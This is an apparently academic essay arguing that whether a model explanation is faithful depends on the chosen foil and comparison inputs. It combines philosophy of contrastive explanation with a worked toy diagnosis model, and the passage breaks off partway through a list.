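# Faithful Compared with What? How the Choice of Contrast Case Affects Whether a Model's Explanation Is Faithful

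## What it means for an explanation of a model to be faithful

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is faithful if it is accurate about why the model produced that output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives examples of people who rely on such explanations, including a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the cause of an error. It also discusses American lenders, who must by law tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection, whether or not a model made the decision. In each case, a false explanation does harm even if it reads well.

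An explanation can give a true reason and still answer a different question from the one someone asked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, gives the example of someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told, "Because she was hot". The reason is true whatever the person expected her to do. It is a good answer if they expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do that too.

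### From input to output

A classifier takes an input, such as a picture or a loan application, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Miller imagines one that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. The model treats the picture as a list of numbers and puts those numbers through a long series of arithmetic steps, whose settings come from training on examples. At the end it has one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

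probability of class *i* = exp(logit of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose a model gives a picture the logits 4 for beetle, 2 for fly, 1 for bee and 0 for spider. The probabilities are then about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the model's output is "beetle". The probability of "beetle" depends on all four logits, so it would fall if only the spider logit rose. The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, called the margin. The margin of beetle over fly is 4 − 2 = 2, which makes "beetle" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "fly". Adding 10 to every logit would change none of these probabilities.

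A language model works in the same way but has far more classes. Its input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token in its vocabulary is a class. The model gives every class a logit, selects the next token using the resulting probabilities, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. "The output" of a language model can therefore mean a single token or a whole answer. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word and acknowledges that developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do. Explanations are meant to provide that understanding.

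### Four forms of explanation

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" as positive. An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output, perhaps +0.6 for "superb", −0.3 for "thin" and close to zero for "the". A rationale picks out some parts as the reasons, such as "acting" and "superb", without scoring them. Researchers often make a rationale by keeping the few highest-scoring parts of an attribution.

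A self-explanation is a language model's account, in words, of its own output, for instance "I rated this review positive because the writer praises the acting". Some models write the explanation after the answer. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, WT5, whose developers trained it to give a prediction and then justify it. Other models write out their reasoning before answering, a format known as chain of thought.

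Finally, a circuit is a set of internal components that supposedly carry out a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to Willison's summary in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, they found that the same prompt in three languages runs through similar circuits.

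### Faithful, plausible and correct

The current usage of "faithful" goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg on models that process language. They call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Neither the word nor the distinction was new (they trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper), but many authors conflated faithfulness with plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg explained why that is dangerous and what it means for testing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

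They also imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system will make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. An explanation can therefore be measurably useful without being faithful.

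Whether the model's output is correct is a separate matter again. A model that labels a beetle "fly" did so for some reason, and a faithful explanation gives that reason, however bad it is. For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg rule out tests that compare an explanation with the words human annotators marked as important: such marks record what the model should have used. They rule out human ratings of explanation quality too, on the ground that people who could tell whether an explanation fits the model would not have needed the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations, describe the resulting trap. When a heatmap lights up an odd region of a picture, the viewer cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model really does rely on that region. (Some of the surveys they compare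 use "correctness" as a name for faithfulness. They mean the correctness of the explanation, which is compatible with a wrong output.)

What is a model's "reasoning process", though? Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition, only a variety of tests, and they extracted three assumptions on which the tests rest:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
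- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not vouch for these assumptions. Researchers mostly used them to refute explanation methods, for example by finding two models with identical predictions but different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it will be wrong on some input. They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, so that one could call a method faithful enough for a certain model and task, or for a certain region of inputs. The three assumptions compare models with models, inputs with inputs, and parts of an input with other parts. None of them involves an output that the model could have given but did not.

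Within the year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized the requirement itself as "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They examined a type of system that first selects some words from a text and then predicts from those words alone. Researchers counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predicting part provably received no other input. But the selecting part could determine the answer and encode it in its choice of words, for example by choosing words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for another. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For one such system, the classifier recovered the decision on film reviews 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and on four-way news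 topics 41% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They acknowledge that this does not prove the system used such a code, but it shows that a highlight can meet the accepted standard of faithfulness while leaving unclear what it tells anyone about the decision. They redefined faithfulness as accurately attributing causality to the model, and went on to build highlights that answer a contrastive question.

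Later work has kept the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues prefer the word "fidelity" but define it much as Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness, and list plausibility separately. They sort the metrics in the literature into 41 groups, of which 18 bear directly on fidelity and three more in part, and they find no universally accepted way to measure it. Palikhe and colleagues keep both terms and define faithfulness causally, so that the reasons given must actually contribute to the prediction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the idea that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds a third quality, utility, meaning whether an explanation helps somebody reach a goal. Sun also trained models to do better on particular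 faithfulness metrics for chain of thought, but the gains did not reliably carry over to other metrics, which suggests that the metrics do not all measure the same thing.

The newest definitions are more explicit about what a verdict of "faithful" depends on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful to a model if it predicts, within a given tolerance, how each intervention in a given family changes the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues regard faithfulness as a shared but incompletely specified relation between explanation and model. To test for it, researchers must first decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing criteria in these terms and proved that three measures from the literature can rank the same two explanations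 in opposite orders. They attribute the disagreement to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open, so more careful measurement would not remove it. They define faithfulness in terms of the model's behaviour rather than its reasoning process, as the older definition did. This fits the tests they analyse, which use only the scores that the model gives to various inputs.

### Fact, foil and comparison input

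The question about Elizabeth has the form "Why P rather than Q?". Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P, the thing that happened, the "fact" and Q, the alternative that did not happen, the "foil". When we explain a model's output, that output is the fact, and the foil is another output the model could have given.

The arthropod classifier shows that the problem in the door example does not depend on human motives. In Miller's simplified table of features, beetles have six legs and two eyes, spiders have eight legs, and flies have six legs and five eyes. Suppose the model uses this table and labels a picture "beetle". "Because it has six legs" explains why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", but not why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because flies also have six legs. To explain that choice, one would have to mention the eyes. A developer who wondered why the model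 had not answered "fly" would learn a true fact about the picture that did not answer the question.

A comparison input is an altered or different input that a tester compares with the actual input. To find out whether the legs influenced the output, the tester has to decide what to replace them with, then run the model on the altered picture. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, ask of any feature's contribution, "the contribution compared to what?" For word counts, zero is a natural choice. A loan model, however, needs a valid salary as input, so the tester has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which. With images, the choice can change the result a good deal. If the comparison input is a uniform grey, the grey pixels in the original seem to have no effect. If it is a blurred copy, the classifier seems to rely on fine texture and ignore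 colour. Other names for comparison inputs include baseline, reference, counterfactual and corrupted prompt.

"Counterfactual" is an especially confusing term because some authors also use it for foils, which Miller warns against. In the study of causes, a counterfactual is a situation in which the supposed cause is absent, whereas a foil is an outcome that did not occur. For a model, the comparison input is an alternative input, and the foil is an alternative output. One can vary either and keep the other fixed. For example, one can use the same picture with altered legs to ask about "spider" and then about "fly", or keep asking about "spider" while altering first the legs and then the eyes. "Contrast case" is a convenient general term for a foil, a comparison input or both.

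Miller's 2019 survey did much to bring this way of thinking into AI research. It drew on more than 250 social science publications, and the first of its four main findings is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, often without saying what Q, the foil, is. (Philosophers dispute whether every why-question has a foil.) Miller saw this as an opportunity for AI, since an explainer needs only the difference between two cases and can leave out most of the causes. He also saw a difficulty, since the system may have to guess the foil. Later work has tried to address both points. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, formalize "Why P but not Q?" in propositional logic. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. If a user names no foil, its method gives the explanations for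 every valid foil. This avoids having to guess the foil, but the user must work out which explanation answers the question they had in mind.

These methods produce explanations. Tests of faithfulness have been slower to include the foil, or alternative output. Even the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues includes comparison inputs but no separate foil, which enters only through the choice of score, such as the logit or probability of the predicted class. So can an explanation be faithful without qualification, or only relative to a contrast? If the contrast matters, which foils and comparison inputs do existing tests assume, and how would a test have to change to make them explicit?

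## Why-questions and the alternatives they presuppose

Philosophers argued about foils long before anyone tried to explain a machine-learning model. In the 1970s Fred Dretske pointed out that moving the stress within a sentence can change whether the sentence is true. In an example that goes back to him, a girl wants a shop's bike or its scooter but can't afford either, so she steals the bike and the police arrest her. Her *stealing* the bike caused the arrest, because the police wouldn't have arrested her for buying it. Her stealing the *bike* did not cause it, because they would also have arrested her for stealing the scooter. Both sentences describe the same theft in the same words, but the stress contrasts it with buying the bike in the first and with stealing the scooter in the second.

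Alan Garfinkel made a similar point about explanations in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), using a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest presumably wants to know why he robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton takes the robbing for granted and explains why he chooses banks. Elliott Sober lists other readings of the question in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*: why Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores, why he robbed them rather than painting them pink, and why he robbed them and Sue did not. Sutton's reply explains why he chose banks over candy stores, but not why he robbed banks and Sue did not, since the money was there for her too.

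### A question in three parts

Bas van Fraassen built a theory on this observation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He regarded an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation had to be a theory of why-questions. He credited the point about contrasting alternatives to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974. Van Fraassen's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If "apple" is stressed, the question may be why Adam ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, and "because he was hungry" is a poor answer. The same answer is good if "eat" is stressed and the question is why he ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, as it may be.

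Three things determine which question someone is asking:

- The topic, P, is the statement that the questioner wants explained, here that Adam ate the apple. It corresponds to the fact.
- The contrast class, X, is a set of statements containing the topic and its alternatives, for instance that Adam ate the pear.
- The relevance relation, R, is the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive, an earlier event or a function.

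The conversation usually makes the contrast class obvious, and psychologists have run experiments on how listeners work it out. The relevance relation can also change with context. If a father asks his son why the porch light is on, he probably wants to hear that they are expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit, he wants to hear about the switch and the current.

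A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives it claims that P is true, that every other member of X is false, that A is true, and that A stands in the relation R to P and X. If P is false, or an alternative is also true, the question needs correcting. For example, if Peter and Paul both have a disease, nobody can explain why Peter rather than Paul has it.

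Van Fraassen thought a good answer must favour the topic over its alternatives, but he found favouring hard to define. Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, the topic is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. Suppose that 98% of people with colds recover after taking vitamin C. The average probability of the two outcomes, recovering and not recovering, is 50%, so vitamin C passes Hansson's test as the explanation of a recovery, even if people recover just as often without it.

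### Why syphilis explains paresis

The recurring example in this literature is paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Sober notes that only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis, but nobody else does. Philip Kitcher traces the example to Michael Scriven, who used it from 1959 on to show that we sometimes explain very unlikely events. A doctor who knew only that a patient had syphilis would predict that the patient wouldn't develop paresis, yet if the patient did, the syphilis would seem to explain it.

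Van Fraassen imagined a mayor with paresis. When his mother asks why he, of all her sons, has this disease, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If someone asks the same question just after hearing that every member of the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, there is no answer. The mayor and his illness are the same in both conversations, but the contrast class has changed from the mother's sons to the members of the club.

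Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, reduced the case to two men. Smith had untreated syphilis and got paresis, and Jones had neither. We can add a third man, Brown, who had untreated syphilis but never got paresis. If, say, one in ten people with untreated syphilis gets paresis, Smith's chance was 10% and Jones's was zero. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, even though Smith was unlikely to get it, because it produces the disease and Jones didn't have it. But it can't explain why Smith rather than Brown got paresis, because both men had syphilis and it doesn't tell us why Smith was among the one in ten.

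### Lewis's account and Lipton's difference condition

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, the branching structure of causes that led up to it. Asking why P happened rather than Q narrows the request to information about P's history that would not also have applied to Q's, had Q happened instead. Lewis asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. One answer is that Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him, since the invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it does not answer the question because it would equally have helped cause a visit to any of the others.

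Lewis's account gives the right result for Smith and Jones. Smith's syphilis was a cause of his paresis, and would not have been a cause of Jones's paresis if Jones had got it. But as Lipton pointed out, the account is too permissive. Smith's syphilis would not have caused Brown's paresis either, because Brown's own syphilis would have done that, so the account also lets Smith's syphilis explain why Smith rather than Brown fell ill. One might repair the account by excluding any kind of cause that the foil would also have had. This rules out syphilis as an explanation in the comparison with Brown, but also in the comparison with Jones, since only people with syphilis get paresis and Jones would therefore have had it too. Lipton rejected this repair for the same reason in Lewis's own example. If Lewis had gone to Oxford, he would no doubt have had an invitation from Oxford, so the repair would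 prevent an invitation from explaining why he went elsewhere.

Lipton concluded that we should look for an actual difference between the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) quotes his "Difference Condition", under which an explanation of why P rather than Q has to name something that caused P, and the history of not-Q must contain no corresponding event. The condition refers to not-Q because Q did not happen, so the actual history is that of Jones staying free of paresis. That history contains no syphilis, so Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Brown's history does contain syphilis, so Smith's syphilis does not explain why Smith rather than Brown has paresis. The condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one infers a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs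 with a similar case where it does not.

Lipton acknowledged that he had no principled definition of "corresponding event", though it is usually clear in practice which events correspond. Smith's syphilis, for example, corresponds to Jones's syphilis and not to Jones's measles. Lipton also acknowledged that he had not worked out what an explanation requires when the cases differ in several ways at once, as real cases nearly always do.

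### Two outcomes, or two cases

The question of why Smith rather than Jones had paresis compares two cases, and both men could have had the disease. Lipton called such foils compatible. A foil is incompatible if the fact rules it out, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. That question compares two possible outcomes of a single case.

Compatible foils are useful because different ones identify different causes of the same event. Suppose we ask why India had a famine in a certain year. If we compare that year with other years in India, the answer may be the drought. If we compare India with other countries that had the same drought, the answer may be that India had failed to build up food reserves.

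Lipton thought that a question with a compatible foil usually stands in for a question about one case. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, we want to know how Smith's past would have differed if he had not got it. That question is too vague on its own, because there are many ways of not getting a disease. Naming Jones makes it definite. We hold Smith's past fixed wherever it resembles Jones's, even in ways the questioner does not know about, and ask what would have had to be different in the rest. Incompatible foils also reduce the vagueness, but in a different way. If we say that a runner lost to a named rival, we have a much better idea of how the race would have gone than if we say only that he lost.

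The difference condition fits incompatible foils less well. It works for Lewis's trip, since one can check whether Oxford sent an invitation too. In the thermometer example, a rise in temperature made the mercury rise rather than fall, but there is no case of falling mercury whose history one could check for the absence of such a rise. Lipton hoped to cover such examples by adding a counterfactual part to the condition, but he did not develop that part.

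### Is "P rather than Q" just "P and not Q"?

In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), Temple argued that contrast adds nothing new. Older theories took "Why P?" to be a question about the statement P. On Temple's view, these theories can also handle contrastive questions. Explaining why P rather than Q would amount to explaining the single statement "P and not Q", with the foil Q as part of the fact to be explained.

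On Lipton's reading of the idea, we first explain P and then observe that P ruled Q out. This fails for compatible foils, since Smith's paresis did not rule out Jones's. It also fails for incompatible foils. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams both run especially well and Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams. If we only had to explain Johnson's victory, anything that explained why Johnson won rather than Christie would also explain why Johnson won rather than Williams.

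Sober gives a logical version of this reply. If P and Q cannot both be true, then P already implies not-Q, and "P and not Q" says no more than P. So if "Why P rather than Q?" only asked why "P and not Q" is true, it would be the same question as "Why P rather than R?" for any other incompatible foil R. But these questions often have different answers. Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because the bank had more money, and the bank rather than the bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them. This argument seems to me decisive for incompatible foils.

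Temple's position is easier to defend for compatible foils, because "Smith got paresis and Jones did not" says more than "Smith got paresis". But explaining the longer statement would still seem to require explaining each half, and Smith's syphilis explains the contrast without explaining why he was among the tenth of people with syphilis who get paresis.

### Two accounts in terms of probability

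Christopher Hitchcock noticed that two groups of philosophers had been working on contrast almost without contact. One followed Dretske and studied causal claims, while the other followed van Fraassen and studied explanations. In *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*, Hitchcock offered a single probabilistic account of both. His 1999 proposal, as Sober reports it, treats "P or Q, but not both" as something the questioner already takes for granted. A factor A is relevant to "Why P rather than Q?" if

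probability of P, given A and (P or Q) ≠ probability of P, given (P or Q)

with the same background assumptions on both sides. Suppose we know that exactly one of Smith and Jones got paresis, but know nothing about their medical histories. The probability that it was Smith is ½. When we learn that Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, it rises to 1, so the syphilis is relevant. If we learn instead that Smith and Brown both had syphilis, the probability that Smith rather than Brown was the one to fall ill stays at ½.

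Sober accepts that the question presupposes "P or Q", but denies that we must therefore calculate on that assumption, because we can ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without supposing that he had only those two options. He also objects that a factor can be relevant without being explanatory. If a coin biased towards tails lands heads, the bias passes Hitchcock's test because it changes the probability of heads, but it hardly explains why the coin landed heads rather than tails.

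Sober's own theory therefore asks for more. A explains why P rather than Q if and only if:

- A and P are true, and Q is false;
- A adequately describes events or processes that cause P and also cause Q not to happen;
- the probability that A gives to P is greater than the probability it gives to Q.

The causes may be separate, as with Smith's syphilis and Jones's lack of it, or there may be only one. A coin's bias towards heads explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails. Sober uses this example against Lipton, whose condition requires two histories, and admits that in 1986 he made the opposite mistake of requiring a common cause. Because the theory requires causes, it also excludes the useless vitamin C.

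If one in ten people with syphilis develop paresis (an invented figure), syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, because Smith's probability was 10% and Jones's was zero. It does not explain why Smith rather than Brown did, because both had a probability of 10%. Nor does it explain why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, because he had a 90% probability of staying free. Sober disagrees on this last question with Hitchcock, on whose test the syphilis is relevant because it raises the probability of paresis. Sober also disagrees with Lipton, who treated the comparison with Jones as a way of asking about Smith alone. Sober's and Lipton's views can be partly reconciled, since Lipton's question about Smith holds fixed only what Smith shares with Jones, while Sober's takes the syphilis as given and asks which outcome is more probable.

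### Can anything explain anything?

The best-known objection to van Fraassen concerns the relevance relation, R, rather than the contrast class. Kitcher and Salmon's *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) argues that he puts no restrictions on R. In his formal theory, "because" means only that the stated reason A stands in the relation R to the topic and the contrast class, and R can apparently be any relation. For any two true statements, there would then be a context in which one is the only explanation of the other. In their example, R is the influence of the stars, and a true description of the positions of the planets counts as an answer to the question why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day of that year.

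Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, replied that this objection misreads van Fraassen. He had written that only scientifically relevant factors can be relevant to an explanation, and that context determines which of them are. Astrology is not an accepted science, so he would reject the question about Kennedy, as his critics do. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the critics misunderstood the role of context.

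The reply lets van Fraassen avoid the absurd conclusion, but Kitcher and Salmon had foreseen that he might add restrictions, and argued that he would then face the traditional problems of explanation again. He would still have to explain what makes a factor scientifically relevant, which the choice of foil cannot determine. Lewis, Lipton and Sober don't have this problem because they all require a cause from the start. The foil only selects among causes, so it cannot make the position of Saturn a cause.

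### Does every explanation have a contrast?

According to Sober, Dretske, Garfinkel and van Fraassen thought that every why-question presupposes an alternative. Lewis disagreed because of chance events. He argued that if a process is truly random, nothing in its actual history differs from the history that the other outcome would have had, so we cannot explain why it gave one result rather than another, however probable the result was. But the event still has causes, and we can answer the plain question "Why did it happen?" by describing them. Sober would allow an explanation of the contrast whenever the process favoured the actual outcome.

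In a similar example from Wesley Salmon, someone draws a ball at random from an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red, and the ball is green. Salmon held that the make-up of the urn explains why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red. Sober agrees with both judgements, but replies that there are other foils, and that the make-up of the urn does explain why the ball was green rather than purple.

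This saves the universal thesis by making it very easy to satisfy. If a foil can be an outcome that nobody considered and that had no chance of happening, it would be surprising if any explanation lacked one. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, is stricter. To exclude nonsense such as "2 + 2 = 4 rather than London is in Asia", he requires that someone could reasonably have expected the foil in the circumstances. For example, Copernicus had to explain why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting over the year, because one would expect a shift if the earth moves. By that standard, purple is a doubtful foil for anyone who knows what is in the urn.

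Another way to save the thesis that every explanation has a foil is to use the bare negation as the foil. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* suggests that even a plain "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be put in contrastive form. But Sober points out that "rather than not" often fails to pick out a definite question, with some exceptions, such as why there are tigers rather than none. Lipton's worry about vagueness supports this point. The universal thesis may be true in form, but a foil usually has to be more specific than "not P" to make the question definite. The Smith and Jones example does not depend on whether all explanations have a foil.

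### Different facts, or different facts worth mentioning?

Lewis and van Fraassen draw opposite conclusions from the example of a car crash. In Lewis's version, one person blames the bald tyre, another the driver's drunkenness, and a third the bad upbringing that made him reckless. Lewis thinks they don't really disagree, because all three causes belong to the crash's causal history and people differ only about which part matters most for their purposes. The whole explanation would be the whole truth about that history, though nobody could ever know or convey it. On his view, asking for part of it is like asking about part of Melbourne's rail and tram network.

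Van Fraassen took his example of a crash from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A carriage-builder blames the brakes, holding the tall shrubbery at the turning fixed and asking what would have happened with better brakes. A civic planner blames the shrubbery, holding the faulty brakes fixed and asking what would have happened with a clear view. Van Fraassen inferred that we cannot simply combine their answers. On his view, an omniscient being would have the information needed to answer every why-question, but that information would not itself be an explanation, because something is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to somebody else.

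The argument from the crash is weaker than it looks, because both claims can be true, and Lewis could put them on the same list. Lloyd and Anderson doubt that the dispute matters much in practice. They compare van Fraassen's theory with one that posits an ideal, complete explanatory text, and argue that both lead people to accept, give and judge the same explanations. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) goes further against van Fraassen by rejecting the view that context helps determine whether an explanation is true.

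Lavelle and colleagues defend the opposite position, using the example of a carton of milk that went sour because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, and if she had, it would have stayed fresh. Lewis would count the Queen's omission as a cause that is seldom worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues hold that her omission does not answer the question of why the milk went sour, because the context has already helped determine what that question is.

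Smith's medical history is the same whether we compare him with Jones or Brown, and in that sense Lewis is right that a foil leaves the facts alone. But a listener who believes that Smith rather than Brown got paresis because Smith had syphilis will conclude that Brown did not have syphilis, or that it worked differently in him. The explanation is therefore misleading, and if "because" claims a difference between the two men, it is false. Lewis's own definition of a contrastive question allows for this. People choose the foil, but their interests do not determine what made the difference or whether a piece of information would also have applied to the foil.

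## The argument that faithfulness is relative to a contrast

The trouble with Smith, Jones and Brown can also arise with a model, and a small enough model lets us check it by arithmetic. Suppose a model chooses between three diagnoses. Each symptom counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and the logits are:

- flu: 3 × fever + 2 × cough
- cold: 2 × cough + 1 × runny nose
- pneumonia: 3 × fever

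The numbers are invented and have no medical meaning. A patient has all three symptoms. Flu scores 5, while cold and pneumonia each score 3, so the model outputs "flu", with a margin of 2 over both other diagnoses. Someone asks why, and the answer is "because of the fever".

We can check this answer by removing only the fever. The margin of flu over cold falls from 2 to −1, and the model now answers "cold". But the margin of flu over pneumonia is still 2, because the fever added 3 to both logits. If we remove only the cough instead, flu keeps its lead over cold but loses its lead over pneumonia.

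| Patient | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia | Flu minus cold | Flu minus pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three symptoms | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Without the fever | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Without the cough | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Without the runny nose | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting one formula from another shows why. In flu minus cold, the cough cancels out, leaving 3 × fever − runny nose. In flu minus pneumonia, the fever cancels out, leaving 2 × cough.

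So "because of the fever" is accurate if the question was why the model chose flu rather than a cold. A doctor who was wondering about pneumonia would wrongly conclude that the model treats fever as a sign of flu rather than pneumonia, and would wrongly expect flu's lead over pneumonia to shrink in a patient without a fever. Only the foil differs between the two cases, since the model, the patient, the output and the wording of the answer are the same.

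Some reasons are still inaccurate whichever foil is chosen. The runny nose counted against flu when compared with a cold and made no difference when compared with pneumonia, so "because of the runny nose" is wrong in both comparisons.

### Compared with which patient?

Taking away the fever meant replacing a 1 with a 0, the value for a healthy person. In that comparison, the fever matters for flu rather than cold. Suppose we instead compare the patient with others on a ward where everyone has a fever. Replacing the patient's fever with another patient's changes nothing, so the fever doesn't matter whether the foil is cold, pneumonia or any diagnosis we might add to the model.

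This is how people ordinarily treat causes that are always present. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, recounts an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, but other barns have those and don't burn. Hesslow proposed that we explain a difference between the case at hand and a reference class, here the other barns. Fever on the feverish ward is like oxygen in the barns, because every patient there has it.

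The question of why flu beat cold for this patient but not for the neighbours has a false premise, because flu leads cold by at least 2 for anyone with a fever. The same question about flu and pneumonia may still have an answer. If the neighbours have no cough, the cough puts flu ahead of pneumonia for this patient but not for them.

### A definition

To judge whether an explanation is faithful, we therefore have to specify six things: the explanation E, the model M, the input x, the fact P, the foil Q and the comparison inputs C. E is faithful relative to Q and C if it accurately describes what led M to P rather than Q on x, compared with the inputs in C.

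For an answer of the form "because of F", with a single comparison input, the effect of F is

margin of P over Q on x − margin of P over Q on x with F's value taken from the comparison input

and the answer is faithful if the effect is positive. With a healthy person as the comparison, the effect of the fever is 3 when the foil is cold and 0 when it is pneumonia. The effect of the runny nose is −1 when the foil is cold. One could set a stricter standard and require that P no longer leads Q after the replacement. Fever passes that test against cold, and cough just passes it against pneumonia, with a tie. An attribution is faithful to the degree that its number for F matches the effect. (With several comparison inputs, one also needs a rule for combining the results.)

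The definition fits easily into the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues, since the margin over a named foil can serve as the score.

There is a further reason to use the margin. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, proposed the test that came up in connection with Smith and Jones: a factor is relevant to "Why P rather than Q?" if it changes the probability of P, given that either P or Q is true. For a classifier that uses the softmax, this probability is

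exp(logit of P) ÷ (exp(logit of P) + exp(logit of Q)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−margin))

The probability of P given "P or Q" depends only on the margin, because all the other classes drop out. It is 0.88 for a margin of 2, 0.5 for a margin of 0 and 0.27 for a margin of −1. Removing the fever lowers the probability of flu given "flu or cold" from 0.88 to 0.27, but leaves the probability of flu given "flu or pneumonia" at 0.88. Hitchcock was writing about chance events, so applying his proposal to logits extends it. He compares the probability given the factor with the probability when we don't know whether the factor is present. The second probability is an average of the cases with and without the factor, so his test gives the same result as removing the factor, provided that the factor is neither certain nor impossible. On the ward, where fever is certain, fever fails his test for every foil.

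Sober's two complaints about Hitchcock's test also apply to models. The first is that a factor can pass the test even if it makes the outcome less likely, as a bias towards tails does when a coin lands heads. The runny nose would pass the test for flu rather than cold in the same way, which is why the definition above requires a positive effect. The second concerns calculating on the assumption "P or Q". Sober mentions that William Roche found cases where adding a third possibility changes the result, and the diagnosis model is one. Given "flu or cold", the cough makes no difference to the probability of flu, but if pneumonia is also possible, removing the cough lowers that probability from 0.79 to 0.47. Anyone who tests a model therefore has to state which alternatives they are considering.

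Sober suggests measuring how well something explains a contrast by subtracting the probability of Q from the probability of P. This is less suitable here because removing the cough reduces the difference in probability between flu and cold from 0.68 to 0.40, even though the cough adds the same amount to both logits. The difference shrinks only because pneumonia takes a larger share of the total probability.

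### Miller's version, without probabilities

Miller reached a similar result using structural models, which represent a system as a set of variables and equations that determine their values. He started from a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of values is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened had those values been different, with certain other variables held fixed, and if no smaller set would do. Miller defined a contrastive cause as a pair consisting of the actual values of some variables and other values of the same variables. The pair explains P rather than Q if:

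- the actual values are at least part of a cause of P;
- Q did not happen;
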